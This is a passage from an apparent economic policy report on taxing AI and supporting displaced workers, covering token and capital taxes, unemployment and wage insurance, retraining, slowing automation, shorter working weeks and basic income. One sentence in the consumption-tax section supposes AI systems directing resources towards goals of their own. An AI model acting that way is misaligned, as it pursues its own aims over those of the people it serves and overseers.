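A token tax avoids some of these problems. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies already bill by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage charge on the bill. Because companies could misreport their use, cloud providers would check the counts, apply a standard rate if checking failed, and inspect the model as a last resort. The number of tokens in the same sentence can vary between models, and the count also varies by language, so the rates would have to differ. Firms that run a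 model on their own computers would be harder to tax.

Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use from a tax on AI, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend the same for the post-labour stage, following Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing inputs to production. But the exemption would cover, for example, a law firm that uses software to review contracts, and so would remove most of the AI that replaces workers from the tax base. The tax would then fall on the AI that consumers buy for themselves, which an ordinary consumption tax would reach anyway.

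Even a tax on all AI spending might not raise enough at present. Michel notes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that AI spending for the following year, optimistically projected at $1.4 trillion, would not cover the federal deficit even if the government took all of it. A 10 percent tax would raise $140 billion if nobody bought less. This is a good objection to relying on such a tax now, but it is weaker for a future in which AI does most of the work, because AI spending would have grown as wages shrank. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes an American proposal aimed at that future, which would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, and care for children and older people if AI caused mass unemployment.

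### Taxing AI that consumes

Consumption taxes would raise little money if hardly any of the economy's output went to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a few owners who already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits, or AI systems that direct resources towards goals of their own. Output would then go into more data centres, and the state would have to tax AI capital directly, including its ordinary return.

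Taxing capital is like harvesting a growing tree, since a large harvest now leaves less tree to harvest later. In the simplest model, where people live entirely on the tax revenue, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent, regardless of how productive the AI is. Under the more realistic assumption that people are less willing to wait for future gains, and with capital growing by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

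The choice of rate matters a great deal to people already out of work. On 1,000 units of capital, a 4 percent rate would raise 48 units in the first year and an 11 percent rate about 130. Capital would grow faster under the lower rate, so that rate would raise more each year after about 14 years. A displaced worker aged 60 would probably still prefer the higher rate, though their grandchildren would probably prefer the lower one.

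Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the corporate income tax could become the basis for this harvest, because it already taxes entities that are not people. It would need rebuilding, because it now lets firms deduct the cost of their equipment and the interest on their loans. Together, these deductions exempt roughly the ordinary return that the harvest is meant to reach.

### Capital that moves abroad

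Owners can respond to any tax on capital by moving the capital elsewhere. Dynan and colleagues expect that a country that raised its rates alone would gain less revenue and lose more growth than one that acted with others. Michel thinks a heavy AI tax would push development offshore. AI companies can also transfer ownership of their software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country without moving any engineers.

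How much revenue a country loses when AI servers move abroad depends on what it taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that at first hosts all the AI computing it uses and later only a fifth. A levy on the value of AI sold in the country still raises about 3.7 percent of output, and a tax on profits that leave for foreign owners about 3.9 percent, because neither depends on where the servers are. A tax on the servers themselves would lose most of its base. When suppliers in the model also respond to the levy by providing less AI, revenue falls further short of expectations as the rate rises.

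Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing AI where people use it, because poorer countries buy AI services but host few of the companies or chips. Taxing sales still leaves out income that foreign owners spend in their own countries. In the European model of Bastani and colleagues, if foreign investors supply all the new machines, the budget worsens even when the government holds public services fixed. The income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax, and it also escapes the capital tax if countries tax investors only where they live. A worker in Slovakia could then lose a job to software owned in California, and the Slovak government could tax only its own shoppers and remaining workers to fund the compensation.

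## Helping displaced workers through the transition

Where other jobs exist, the state does not have to replace a displaced worker's whole income permanently. She loses pay while she looks for work, and usually loses more afterwards because the new job pays less. Time out of work accounted for at most a quarter of the losses Jacobson and colleagues measured in Pennsylvania. Unemployment insurance, the main help most rich countries offer, covers only the pay lost during that time.

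### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance pays a weekly sum based on past wages, for about six months in most states. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, in *Is AI coming for your job?*, points out that half of unemployed workers find a job within three months, so the payments usually last long enough. The United States has no programme for people who take much longer. Their spending drops sharply when the benefit ends, according to research cited in Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026).

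The traditional objection to extending unemployment benefits is that they encourage people to put off taking a job. Congress extended them during the Great Recession and the pandemic, and the studies Anthropic cites found that this did little to discourage job search. But vacancies were scarce in those slumps, so a permanent extension might have a larger effect in a strong labour market.

A bigger failing of unemployment insurance is that most of the people it is meant for never receive it. Almost 75 percent of unemployed Americans who might have qualified in 2022 did not apply, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a briefing from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. Confusing rules deterred some, and the application process deterred others. Contractors, many part-timers and people looking for a first job generally can't claim. If AI is hurting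 young people mainly because firms have stopped hiring them, unemployment insurance does little for the group with the most evidence of harm.

Unemployment claims may also arrive all at once. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. During the pandemic, states took months to put emergency benefit extensions in place because their computer systems were old. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would set a national minimum benefit and extend payments automatically when unemployment rises.

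Edwards thinks the main obstacle to a long-term programme is health insurance. A US law, COBRA, lets people who lose a job stay on their former employer's health plan, but they must also pay the employer's share of the cost. Some of the extra deaths that Sullivan and von Wachter found among displaced men could come from this gap in coverage, though they did not test this. Edwards also suggests letting people choose a public job, such as census work, instead of benefits.

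### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily pays workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower wage in their next job. The American version was open to workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and paid half the difference for up to two years. Under its latest rules, the total could not exceed $10,000, and anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year got nothing.

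Suppose a worker loses an $80,000 job, finds one at $50,000 and expects to work for another 20 years. Half of the $30,000 gap is $15,000 a year. The table's figures are for a gap that never narrows, with each year counted for 5 percent less than the one before, as in Davis and von Wachter's calculations.

| | Amount | Share of her lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over 20 years | $390,000 | |
| Half the gap for two years, no cap | $30,000 | 8% |
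| Half the gap for two years, $10,000 cap | $10,000 | 3% |
| Half the gap for all 20 years | $195,000 | 50% |

Her loss is larger than most. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that long-serving displaced workers typically lose 15 to 25 percent of their pay for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 in all. A worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $64,000 would be near the middle of that range and would have earned too much in the new job to receive anything.

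Two years of wage insurance therefore provides little compensation, and the better argument for it is that it gets people back to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 people who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared workers just over the minimum age of 50 with workers just under it, who could get training and longer unemployment benefits but no wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which keeps some people out of work. To correct for this, they used workers from firms whose applications for trade help the government had rejected. Those workers faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance at any age.

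Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four years. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, about 26 percent, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work roughly three months earlier. For the worker in the example, three more months at the new wage would be worth $12,500, more than the capped payment.

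Hyman and colleagues explain the effect with a model of job search. The subsidy makes people more willing to accept lower-paid jobs and to search harder for work. Because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, searching harder early on also helps them later. The study found no sign of lower wages or worse employers, although critics had feared that people would settle for bad jobs and be stuck in them when the payments stopped. The subsidy also did not move people into growing industries, which its advocates had hoped it would. The government gained financially because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

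Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. A Canadian experiment in five cities paid 75 percent of the gap for two years, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few people did, and the effects were modest. The German scheme paid 50 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second, and required workers to apply before they started the new job. Take-up stayed low even after researchers told eligible people about the scheme, and the estimated effects were too imprecise to be useful. Hyman and colleagues blame these conditions. Over 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. This explanation is plausible, but the favourable evidence still comes from one study of older workers in a programme that few people used.

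A national scheme might work less well. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary for the New York Federal Reserve, the same economists warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. When vacancies are scarce, a subsidised worker who returns to work quickly may also take a job that another unemployed person would have got.

### Retraining

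Government training has a mixed record. In a large federal trial run by the research firm Mathematica, career counselling and job-search help raised earnings modestly, but access to money for training did not clearly raise them further in the first two and a half years.

Sectoral programmes, which train people for jobs that local employers need to fill, have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of them in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2020). In one trial, WorkAdvance, providers screened applicants, taught them skills for fields such as information technology and health care, and kept helping them after they found work. Earnings rose by at least a tenth across the programmes and by a third or more in the best of them, mostly because people entered better-paid industries.

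The people in these trials were low-wage workers who had passed a screening. A course that raises someone's pay from $35,000 a year to $42,000 is a success, but a worker who used to earn $80,000 and could already get a $50,000 job would be worse off taking the job it leads to. Sectoral training is therefore more promising for a displaced cashier than for a displaced analyst. This training also depends on employers knowing which jobs will last, which is harder if AI is changing the occupation people are training for.

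Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists other people's ideas, including a proposal from the think tank American Compass to pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. Employers know better than officials what skills they need, though some would collect the money for training they had already planned. The list also includes a complaint that American tax law lets firms deduct the whole cost of an AI system immediately but restricts deductions for training staff.

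### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest precedent for a programme aimed at AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress set up in 1962 to help people who lost jobs to imports. Workers filed a petition, and the Department of Labor investigated whether trade had caused the layoffs. If it had, workers who enrolled in training received unemployment benefits for longer. The wage insurance that Hyman and colleagues studied was the alternative for older workers. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for new applicants in 2022.

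Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes a programme that failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, reports that only 37 percent of those who did get training found work in the occupation they had trained for. But an earlier study by Hyman, which compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, found that having a petition approved raised earnings by roughly $50,000 over ten years.

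The economists Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined an equivalent programme for automation, with initial funding of about $700 million a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced workers over three years, or about 2.5 million a year, so the funding would come to $280 per worker. If one in ten qualified, it would come to $2,800 each, which might pay for a short course. Mittal and Manning would let the programme grow with the number of layoffs.

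A harder problem is deciding who qualifies. An investigator could look up whether imports of a firm's product had risen, but a firm that cuts its accounts department may be responding to software, a weak market and a new manager at once. Even economists with national payroll data still disagree about how much of the fall in youth hiring AI has caused. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* both favour strengthening the safety net for everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. This seems the better design while other jobs exist, since the worker's loss is the same whatever caused it. A programme just for AI would be easier to finance with a tax on AI companies, but a government could use such a tax to fund general support too.

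### The plans of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, who was proposing wage insurance as early as 1986, set out the costs of a plan for workers displaced by AI (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*). By a rough calculation, if a million displaced Americans a year took jobs that paid $15,000 less and the state covered half the gap for two years, the insurance would cost about $15 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of GDP. That is affordable mainly because it replaces so little of the loss; in the extreme scenario for 2030, keeping pay in cognitive occupations at the level it would have reached without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP.

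In November, Equitable Growth published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a plan based on the principle that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Its earlier study of trade assistance had concluded that programs should have enough money for the size of the disruption, deliver help fast and let workers choose their own path. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers with a temporary problem, and a separate income guarantee for those whose joblessness lasts.

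Anthropic, which sells the technology in question, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. It says it does not aim to displace workers but may do so.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
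| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

The extreme scenario for 2030, with unemployment of 11.9 percent, would fall in the middle row. Unemployment is easy to measure, but the rate doesn't count people who stop looking for work or take a large pay cut. Anthropic therefore recommends watching wages and the labour share as well. The company also warns that some tools for a temporary shock could do harm if most work disappeared for good, because they tie income more closely to jobs.

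The order of the proposals suits an AI company. Anthropic's 2025 list of outside ideas placed taxes on AI use among the measures for moderate disruption. In its own framework eight months later, those taxes appear only in the last row, as one option for further study. Anthropic does say it is willing to pay its fair share, and it would fund some of the investment accounts with shares in AI companies.

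Other proposals would involve institutions besides the state. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which might bring in people who now don't apply. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, has raised $500 million for Raise Us, a fund to improve how America trains workers (Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*). Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, object that past programmes failed and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. The training results partly support their objection, but the wage insurance results count against it, since that subsidy put people back in work.

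### Slowing automation down

Most of these tools help workers after a firm has dismissed them. Some economists argue that the state should also make firms automate more slowly. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi start from the fact that displaced workers take time to move into new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. Someone who lives on $20,000 while she retrains and expects to earn $60,000 afterwards would, by the logarithmic rule, value a dollar now three times as much as a dollar later. The firm that replaced her can borrow at perhaps 5 percent, so it values the two dollars nearly equally and ignores the fact that she loses income when a dollar is worth most to her. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation while workers move, even if it cares only about efficiency, and that slowing it would bring gains even alongside generous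 social insurance.

In *Optimal Gradualism* (2023), Lehr and Restrepo make a related case for temporary taxes on new technology, phased out as workers adjust. Slower change causes fewer layoffs because employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave by choice. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, 5 percent of them leave each year, and software can take over half the jobs. Employers could then eliminate those 50,000 jobs without layoffs if they spread the cuts over about 14 years.

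| | Automated over two years | Automated over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs removed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Workers who leave by choice | 8,750 | 38,750 |
| Layoffs | 41,250 | 11,250 |

The slower path avoids 30,000 layoffs, but people spend an extra 200,000 years in total doing work that software could have done. If the software saves $20,000 a year per job, the delay costs $4 billion, or about $133,000 for each layoff avoided. That is less than the $220,000 that a typical long-serving worker loses. If the software saves $60,000 a year per job, each avoided layoff costs $400,000, and it would be cheaper to automate at once and pay every displaced worker the full $220,000. Delay makes most sense for so-so automation, which saves little per job, or where the state would never pay the compensation.

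Delay also hurts newcomers. On the two-year path, employers in the occupation start hiring again in the third year, to replace people who leave, but on the ten-year path they hire nobody for a decade.

The model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas gives another reason for delay, which doesn't depend on sympathy for workers. In the earlier example, each layoff saved a firm 20 and cost its industry 35 in lost sales, of which the firm bore only 3.5. A tax of 31.5 on each automated job would make the firm bear the full 35, so it would keep the worker. If AI were much cheaper and saved the firm 70, the firm would pay the tax and automate, which would also be better for the industry as a whole. The tax blocks only the layoffs that cost the industry more than they save the firm.

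Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the alternatives do less. A firm that gains from a layoff still gains from it under a profit tax or a basic income. Firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement. Giving workers a share of profits reduces the problem but does not remove it. Retraining and wage insurance help by restoring lost spending. If displaced workers recovered 65 percent of their old pay instead of 30, each layoff would cost the industry 17.5 in sales, less than the 20 it saved, and the trap would disappear in this example. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, as optimists expect, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. The studies of displaced workers suggest that people with long service are unlikely to find such jobs. Nobody has measured whether lost spending is large enough to matter across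 a whole economy.

The strongest practical objection to slowing automation is that a country that does so alone may lose business to others. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to tax AI, replies that he is "not interested in a race to the bottom" with China, and sees delayed layoffs as a benefit of his tax. His reply is stronger as a moral argument than as an economic one, since a firm that loses its customers to a foreign rival will dismiss its workers anyway. The risk is smaller for work that has to be done locally, such as serving shoppers, than for software or call centres.

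Anthropic also says that a firm that slows down alone loses its market to others, so any rules should bind the whole field. It would support such rules only at around 10 percent unemployment. If most automation layoffs come in the first year of a recession, many of the jobs a delay could protect would be gone before the rules took effect.

### Steering technology towards workers

Governments could use research grants, taxes and public purchasing to encourage inventions that raise the demand for labour, rather than slowing all automation. For example, a hospital might buy software that helps nurses spot infections before it buys software that replaces its clerks. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Korinek and Stiglitz find that this approach is more beneficial when the safety net is weak, because it raises workers' incomes without government payments.

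It is hard to predict which inventions will help workers. Few officials in 1980 would have forecast that spreadsheets would hurt bookkeepers and help analysts. Augmentation may not help people already in a job either, since Kogan and colleagues found that it could cut their pay even as their occupation's total pay rose.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering innovation becomes more useful as technology starts to reduce the value of labour, but less useful past a certain point, because even well-chosen inventions can no longer raise wages much. The government then does better to let machines do the work and redistribute the income.

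## Sharing the remaining work through shorter hours

When machines leave less work for people, employers can dismiss some workers and keep the rest on full time, or keep everyone and shorten the week. In April 2026, Tabarrok compared 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week for all as two ways of dividing the same hours. He argued on Marginal Revolution that governments have more control over how work is distributed than over how AI affects it, and suggested declaring an "AI dividend" of extra holidays. A shorter week has an advantage over cash, since even very small jobs seem to keep much of the mental-health benefit of work, but it raises the problem of how to maintain workers' pay.

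### What a three-day week does to pay

Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week at $25 an hour. New software lets it produce the same output with 2,400 hours of work a week instead of 4,000.

| | People employed | Weekly pay of each | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Layoffs | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Three-day week, same hourly pay | 100 | $600 | $60,000 |
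| Three-day week, same weekly pay | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

A three-day week at the old hourly rate saves the firm exactly as much as laying off 40 people. The 60 who would have kept their jobs each give up $400 a week, or $24,000 in all, which pays the other 40 people $600 each. This kind of work-sharing transfers money from some workers to others, and the owners contribute nothing.

To keep weekly pay at $1,000, hourly pay has to rise 67 percent, to $41.67. Output per hour has also risen 67 percent, so this raise would give workers the entire gain and leave nothing to pay for the software. If the software costs $10,000 a week, the firm can spend at most $90,000 on wages, or $900 per person, without ending up worse off than before. Even $900 may be too much if a rival lays off 40 percent of its staff and cuts its prices. Customers then receive the gain, and the firm that kept everyone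 on at $900 loses business.

For a whole country, the rise in output per hour needed to preserve weekly pay also depends on the labour share. If workers kept 60 percent of income, a 67 percent rise would be enough. If their share fell to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, output per hour would have to rise by about 120 percent. Matching the pay they could have expected after ten years on the no-AI path would then take a rise of about 170 percent.

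### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes thought that growing wealth would let people work shorter hours. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He expected "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, to be temporary. People would eventually have most of what they needed and would prefer free time. They would still want a little work to be content, so he proposed sharing what remained as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week.

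Keynes was right about growth. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that British income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. But men's paid work fell by only a little more than a quarter, from about 2,500 hours a year, while the 15-hour week Keynes predicted would have meant 780 hours a year.

Economists have several explanations for why working hours have not fallen further. Someone whose hourly pay doubles can afford to work less, but each hour off then costs twice as much in lost pay. New products also gave people new reasons to earn, and people kept spending to match their neighbours. Keynes had admitted that the desire to be ahead of others might have no limit, but he expected other needs to matter more. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points instead to the well-off, who it says have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s.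 That can't fully explain the pattern in the United States, because hours there had largely stopped falling by about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023).

Crafts also points out that people took much of their extra free time in retirement. A 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more lifetime hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931, and about 70 percent of the increase came in retirement. Workers have to save for those years, which is one reason they still work far more than 15 hours a week. Tabarrok counts longer retirement as another way to share work, but it does little for a displaced 25-year-old.

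### How fast hours have fallen

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, compiled yearly hours of work for 14 countries. Their figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers, and those from 1950 on cover all workers, including part-timers.

| Hours of work per year | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,096 | 3,284 |
| 1913 | 2,900 | 2,723 |
| 1929 | 2,316 | 2,128 |
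| 1938 | 1,756 | 2,187 |
| 1950 | 2,008 | 2,372 |
| 2000 | 1,878 | 1,463 |

Most of the decline in American working hours came before 1950. After the Second World War, European unions pressed governments for shorter weeks and longer holidays, while American unions gave up on cutting hours as their members sought to buy more. Huberman and Minns also found that hours tended to be longer where wages were more unequal. If automation widens pay gaps among people who still have jobs, they might want to work longer hours.

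Holidays account for almost half of the gap in working hours between Germany and the United States in 2000, when Germans had 42.5 days off a year and Americans had 20. Giving Americans as many holidays as Germans would cut their working year by about 180 hours, or 10 percent. Tabarrok's three-day week would need a cut of about 720 hours, or 90 working days, so a few extra holidays would provide only a small part of it.

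The long decline in working hours that Tabarrok cites as a precedent took 130 years. Hours fell much faster in the Depression, when the American government urged firms to share work, but they rose again afterward. Even at the pace of 1929 to 1938, a 40 percent cut would take about 17 years. By contrast, in the extreme scenario for 2030, 18 percent of cognitive workers are out of work within four years.

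### What happened when governments cut hours

France has run the largest modern test of work sharing. To reduce unemployment, the government announced in 1998 that the standard week would fall from 39 to 35 hours with no loss of pay, starting in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Paying the same for 35 hours as for 39 raises the hourly wage by 11.4 percent, so the state also cut payroll taxes for firms that reached an agreement on shorter hours.

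*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues) uses the different starting dates to estimate the effects. Total hours worked per firm fell by about 6 percent, partly because firms shifted towards part-time jobs, but employment did not change overall. If firms had replaced every lost hour by hiring, employment would have risen by about 11 percent. Estevão and Sá (2008) also compared large and small firms and found no effect on total employment, but they found more turnover because firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. In surveys, women seemed to gain from the change, but managers were worse off.

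French official estimates are more favourable. According to a news digest, Particle.news' *France Reappraises Jospin's 35-Hour Workweek Legacy*, government statisticians credit the reform with 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, although its supporters had hoped for a million. The state paired the shorter week with tax relief for employers that has cost €11 billion to €13 billion a year since 2006, or roughly €28,000 to €43,000 per job each year. That figure overstates the cost per job if the relief had other benefits, but tax cuts on low wages might have created some of those jobs without any change in hours.

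*The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) uses industry-level data to study working-time reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007. Hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment did not increase. *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* reports that when French planners returned to the idea of reducing working hours in 1993, there was no evidence that shorter hours had created jobs in Germany or the Netherlands either.

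Short-time work schemes have a narrower aim: to save existing jobs in a slump. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, a firm with too few orders cuts hours instead of staff, and the state replaces about 60 percent of the take-home pay its workers lose, or slightly more for parents. Ignoring taxes, someone who earned $1,000 for a five-day week and was cut to three days would receive $840, including $240 from the state. The firm keeps trained people and can restore their hours when orders return. If software has permanently taken over the work, hours may not recover even when orders do, and the state would go on paying people to stay in jobs that no longer require full-time work.

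These reforms mostly cut hours by a tenth or less, in economies where plenty of work remained. They are good evidence against using a shorter week to create jobs, but weaker evidence about using it to prevent layoffs when firms need fewer hours anyway.

### Four-day weeks

Most recent trials follow a rule called 100–80–100, under which employees keep 100 percent of their pay for 80 percent of the hours if they deliver 100 percent of the output, which requires output per hour to rise by 25 percent. The largest study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. Each organisation first reorganised its work, for example to collaborate more efficiently, and then tried the shorter week for six months.

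Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mental and physical health also improved. Employees at 12 comparison companies did not show these improvements. People cut their week by about five hours on average, rather than eight, and those who cut more gained more, the news service HealthDay reports. Much of the improvement came from sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their jobs.

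The companies volunteered, so they probably expected a shorter week to suit them. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* shows that the journal rejected an early version of the study, which had no comparison group, and reconsidered after an appeal. The reviewers pointed out that employees reported their own health and hours, and that people who wanted to keep their Fridays off had a reason to answer favourably. One doubted that nurses and other care workers could make up eight lost hours by working "smarter". The comparison companies address only part of this, because firms were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that wellbeing was still high after a year and that Fan and colleagues call for randomised studies.

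A smaller study, *An organizational working time reduction and its impact on three domains*, is less encouraging. Employees who worked six fewer hours a week showed no clear change in general wellbeing after nine months, and they enjoyed their work less, though the women reported less conflict between work and family.

The rule about output matters more to displaced workers than any of these scores. A firm that produces as much in four days as it did in five has no extra work to offer anyone else. A hospital that cut its nurses' week by a fifth and could not speed up their work would have to hire and pay a quarter more nurses. Shorter weeks at full pay therefore cost employers little unless they create jobs. They could still prevent layoffs at a firm that would otherwise have used the same productivity gain to cut staff.

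OpenAI has proposed similar trials. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that governments encourage employers and unions to test a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, while keeping output and service levels constant. If a test succeeds, the time saved could become a permanently shorter week or, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports, extra paid leave. Employers could also provide this "efficiency dividend", as OpenAI calls it, through higher wages or better benefits. OpenAI describes all its ideas as exploratory.

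The proposal would give workers some of the gain from AI at firms that choose to take part. It would not help people who have already lost their jobs, and a firm that can save more by cutting staff would need a large incentive to join. The company would presumably welcome a plan that makes its product more popular with employees, but that is no reason to think the plan would fail.

### Why the hours may not go round

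George's lump-of-labour objection applies well to work-sharing laws. A government that shortens the working week to create jobs assumes that firms will want the same total hours of labour at the new hourly cost. If weekly pay stays the same, that cost rises and machines become more attractive. The paralegal in the earlier example costs $15 a review. A three-day week at full pay would raise that to $25, so software costing $20 a review, which was not worth buying before, would now replace her.

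Supporters can reply that sharing work at the old hourly rate avoids this problem, though workers then earn less. They can also point out that employment in France did not fall when hourly pay rose by 11 percent, although the payroll tax cuts helped.

Another obstacle is that people can't easily do each other's jobs. In the extreme scenario for 2030, office workers are out of work while electricians are scarce. Shortening the electricians' week would give an unemployed analyst nothing to do and would make electricians scarcer still. Hours can be shared within an occupation, though, and there the arithmetic looks better. If cognitive workers shared their remaining work in that scenario, a week of about 34 hours instead of 40 would bring their unemployment down from 18 to 3 percent. With hourly pay 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, weekly pay would be about 25 percent below it. That is a large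 loss, but if wages alone had adjusted, their pay would have fallen by 42 percent. (This treats all office work as one occupation, and a lawyer can't take over a programmer's Thursdays.)

Each employee also brings costs that don't depend on hours, such as recruitment, training and, in the United States, health insurance. If these come to $200 a week, a worker paid $25 an hour costs the firm $30 an hour over a 40-hour week but $33.33 over 24 hours. The firm in the first example would pay $8,000 a week more to keep 100 people on three days than to keep 60 on five. Workers have fixed costs too, such as commuting, which is a reason to cut days rather than shorten them. Governments could reduce the employer's cost by separating health insurance from jobs, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes.

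Employers may use the time that automation saves to get more work done. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, says in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that AI cut an eight-hour job to two hours, "but now I can get 20 hours of work". The US head of the accounting firm KPMG expects to hire more people. Where customers buy the extra output, workers can keep their jobs without a shorter week, although they may be busier.

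Tabarrok answers that governments can legislate for time off, as European governments did with holidays. A law also helps people who would like to work less but fear falling behind colleagues who work more. It protects a firm from domestic rivals that keep longer hours, but not from foreign ones.

### When an hour of work earns too little

Sharing work can only divide the pay that people still earn. In Tabarrok's techno-optimist case, workers who shared the remaining work evenly would each earn about what they do today and have much more free time, though they would earn less than they would have without AI. Many people would accept that. In case A, an equal division would leave every worker with a third of their old pay.

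The limit is clearest when machines can do everything and an hour of work pays no more than the cost of the computing that would replace it. The accountant whose work is worth $6 an hour would earn $144 in a 24-hour week, and would need to work 100 hours to earn the $600 that the three-day week paid in the first example. To make a living at that wage, she would need longer hours or income from a source other than work.

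## Paying people when most work is gone, and making the payments last

Once an hour of work earns no more than the computing that could replace it, most people need an income that does not come from a job. A state could send them cash (a universal basic income), provide essential services for free (universal basic services), give each of them income-earning assets (universal basic capital), or own the assets itself and pay out the returns (a sovereign wealth fund). The amount displaced workers receive matters at least as much as the method, and depends on the share of output the state can collect.

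### What a share of output pays each adult

Each adult's yearly payment is the share multiplied by total output and divided by the number of adults. The United States produces about $32 trillion a year and has about 270 million adults, so each 1 percent of output would pay every adult about $1,200. The last column below uses Tabarrok's techno-optimist case, in which output after ten years is 2.59 times today's. The column ignores inflation and population growth.

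| Share of output | Yearly payment per adult, today's output | Yearly payment per adult, techno-optimist output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,200 | $3,100 |
| 5.3% | $6,300 | $16,300 |
| 10% | $11,900 | $30,700 |
| 25% | $29,600 | $76,700 |

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would take 10 percent of output today, but only 4 percent in the techno-optimist economy.

The transfer of 5.3 percent of output would make up the average worker's loss in that case. If every adult is counted as a worker, pay would average about $87,000 without AI and $70,000 with it, including what employers spend on health insurance and pensions. But in the worst case, where a quarter of workers collect all the wages, each of the others would have $16,300 instead of $87,000. Paying every adult $87,000 would take 28 percent of output, and paying that amount only to the displaced would take 21 percent.

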